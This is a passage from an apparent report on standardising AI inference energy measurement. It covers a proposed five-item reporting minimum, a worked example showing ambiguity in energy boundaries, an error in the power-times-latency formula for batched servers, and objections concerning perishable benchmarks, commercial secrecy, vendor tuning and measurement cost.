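Energy per inference is a common unit in this field and is clearer than energy per token because the inputs usually have a fixed size. It is harder to decide what the measurement should include, since many of these devices also send data by radio. Almeida's group cite research in which sending one kilobyte over 100 metres took as much energy as nearly three million processor instructions. A study that leaves out the radio could miss most of the difference in energy use between analysing data on the device and sending it elsewhere. The group found little standardisation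 in equipment, procedures or reporting, which makes results hard to reproduce or compare.

### A five-item reporting minimum

Singh, Pflueger and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack*, propose a short list that every inference benchmark should report. The group work at Dell, which makes servers. Their list contains:

1. The sustained power of the whole platform, measured over at least 60 seconds of continuous inference.
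2. Latency, the time an inference takes, from at least 1,000 runs after warm-up. Researchers should give the mean, the median and the values that 95% and 99% of runs do not exceed.
3. Energy per inference, calculated as mean power multiplied by mean latency, with both values.
4. The time needed to compile the model, which means translating it into instructions for the chip.
5. The GPU model, the versions of the driver, CUDA toolkit and other software, the number format and the batch size.

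CUDA is NVIDIA's software for programming its GPUs. The last item matters because software can greatly change energy use. Singh's group give results from an earlier study that ran the image classifier ResNet-152 on a Jetson AGX Orin. One inference took 2.28 ms and 0.065 J with NVIDIA's TensorRT software, compared with 285.5 ms and 4.054 J with ONNX Runtime on the same type of board. ONNX Runtime drew about half the power but ran for 125 times as long, so it used 62 times as much energy.

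For the invented job, the list rules out the 600 Wh figure, which covers only the GPU, but does not make clear which of the other three to report. "Sustained power" suggests the server's full 900 Wh, but the list does not forbid subtracting idle power, which gives 660 Wh. "Platform" is also ambiguous, because elsewhere in the paper the group describe full platform power as including cooling. If that means only the server's fans, the answer is 900 Wh, but if it includes the building's cooling, a laboratory could justify 1,080 Wh.

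The possible results therefore still range from 660 to 1,080 Wh, a factor of 1.6, compared with 1.8 without the list. If everyone included idle power, the factor would fall to 1.2. Adding one line, "whole server at the wall socket, idle power included, no facility overhead", would make 900 Wh the only possible result.

Most of the list does not apply to training runs, because training has no latency per request. The list also does not define what counts as one inference. For a chatbot, one inference could be a token or a complete answer, and the required details do not include the number of tokens.

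The energy formula causes a larger error when a server handles several requests together. Suppose the invented server draws 450 W and always has eight requests in progress, each of which takes two seconds. It completes four requests a second:

power × latency = 450 W × 2 s = 900 J

power ÷ requests per second = 450 W ÷ 4 per second = 112.5 J

The server uses 450 J and completes four requests each second, so the correct figure is 112.5 J per request. The proposed formula gives eight times as much because it attributes the server's full power to every request in progress. The formula works when requests run one at a time, as on a small device running a single model. For a busy server, researchers should divide power by the number of requests completed per second.

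The list also omits some factors that the group themselves identify as sources of disagreement. Their table of these sources includes chip temperature, which can slow a chip during a long run, but a laboratory could meet the 60-second rule before the chip has fully warmed up. Nor does the list include the type of power meter or its error. Masthan Ali's group suggest that a common protocol should also cover the treatment of idle power, the number of repetitions and how busy the system is.

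Even so, the list would improve on current practice. Singh's group say that papers almost never report energy per inference as a main result, and that any power figures usually cover only the accelerator.

### Objections to standardising

Measurement methods go out of date quickly. Singh's group call benchmarks "perishable" because a new version of a driver or serving program can shift performance by 10 to 30%. Workloads also change. Energy per token suited simple chatbots, but Masthan Ali's group argue that it may not be enough for agents that search, reason and use other programs. They suggest measuring energy per completed task or successful answer instead.

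This is a good argument against fixing a workload for many years, but a weaker one against fixing definitions. A kilowatt-hour at the wall socket means the same thing for an old network as for a new one, and so does a statement that idle power is included. A standard can keep these definitions and publish new workloads each year. The EU could do the same by defining the boundary in a delegated act and leaving the choice of test models to a document that is easier to update. Otherwise, every change of test model would have to wait for Parliament and the Council to decide whether to object.

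Singh's group also propose storing each benchmark in a container with all its software. This would help other researchers repeat an old result, but the result would still become outdated as people moved to newer software.

Garland and Heneghan note that providers keep their models' architectures and serving arrangements secret for commercial reasons. Providers rarely disclose batch sizes, hardware generations or how busy their machines are, which competitors could use to estimate a service's costs.

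A provider can still publish a total without its components, as Google did for the median Gemini prompt, but outsiders then cannot check the total or adjust it for comparison with another company's. An independent auditor could inspect the confidential records and confirm that the total follows a standard boundary. The AI Act already gives regulators access to the energy documentation, but it does not require them to publish a checked figure. Garland and Heneghan ask providers to report energy separately for different kinds of task. Customers could then combine these figures to match their own use, without knowing how the provider runs its servers.

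**Vendors tune their systems to whatever a fixed benchmark measures.** In the Jetson results, the image classifier Swin-T took 3.95 ms and used 0.108 J with TensorRT, and took 5.28 ms and used 0.085 J with TVM, another program for running neural networks. A vendor judged on speed would choose TensorRT, which uses 27% more energy. The ranking can also change with the batch size, so Singh's group advise testing at the batch size used in service.

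Tuning is useful if customers receive the same settings, since it reduces their energy use too, but it is a problem if the settings help only in the test. Organisers can make test-only tuning harder by testing several loads, changing the inputs between rounds and auditing some entries. Measuring a live service avoids an artificial workload, but the result then depends on what its users ask. Without a standard, a vendor can choose the test as well as the settings.

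In 2024, AI Office officials said that the high cost of measurement was a burden on companies and asked standards groups to look for a comparable method. An approved analyser costs thousands of dollars, and installing one on every server would be impractical. A strict rule could favour large companies over university groups and small firms.

A laboratory can, however, use an analyser to calibrate one server of each type and rely on built-in sensors for the rest, provided that it reports the remaining error. This is less exact but much cheaper than fitting an analyser to every machine. A common method could also save money for companies that would otherwise prepare different figures for regulators, customers and benchmarks. Much of the missing information would cost nothing to report. In the 63 papers without a named tool, one sentence would have been enough to name it.
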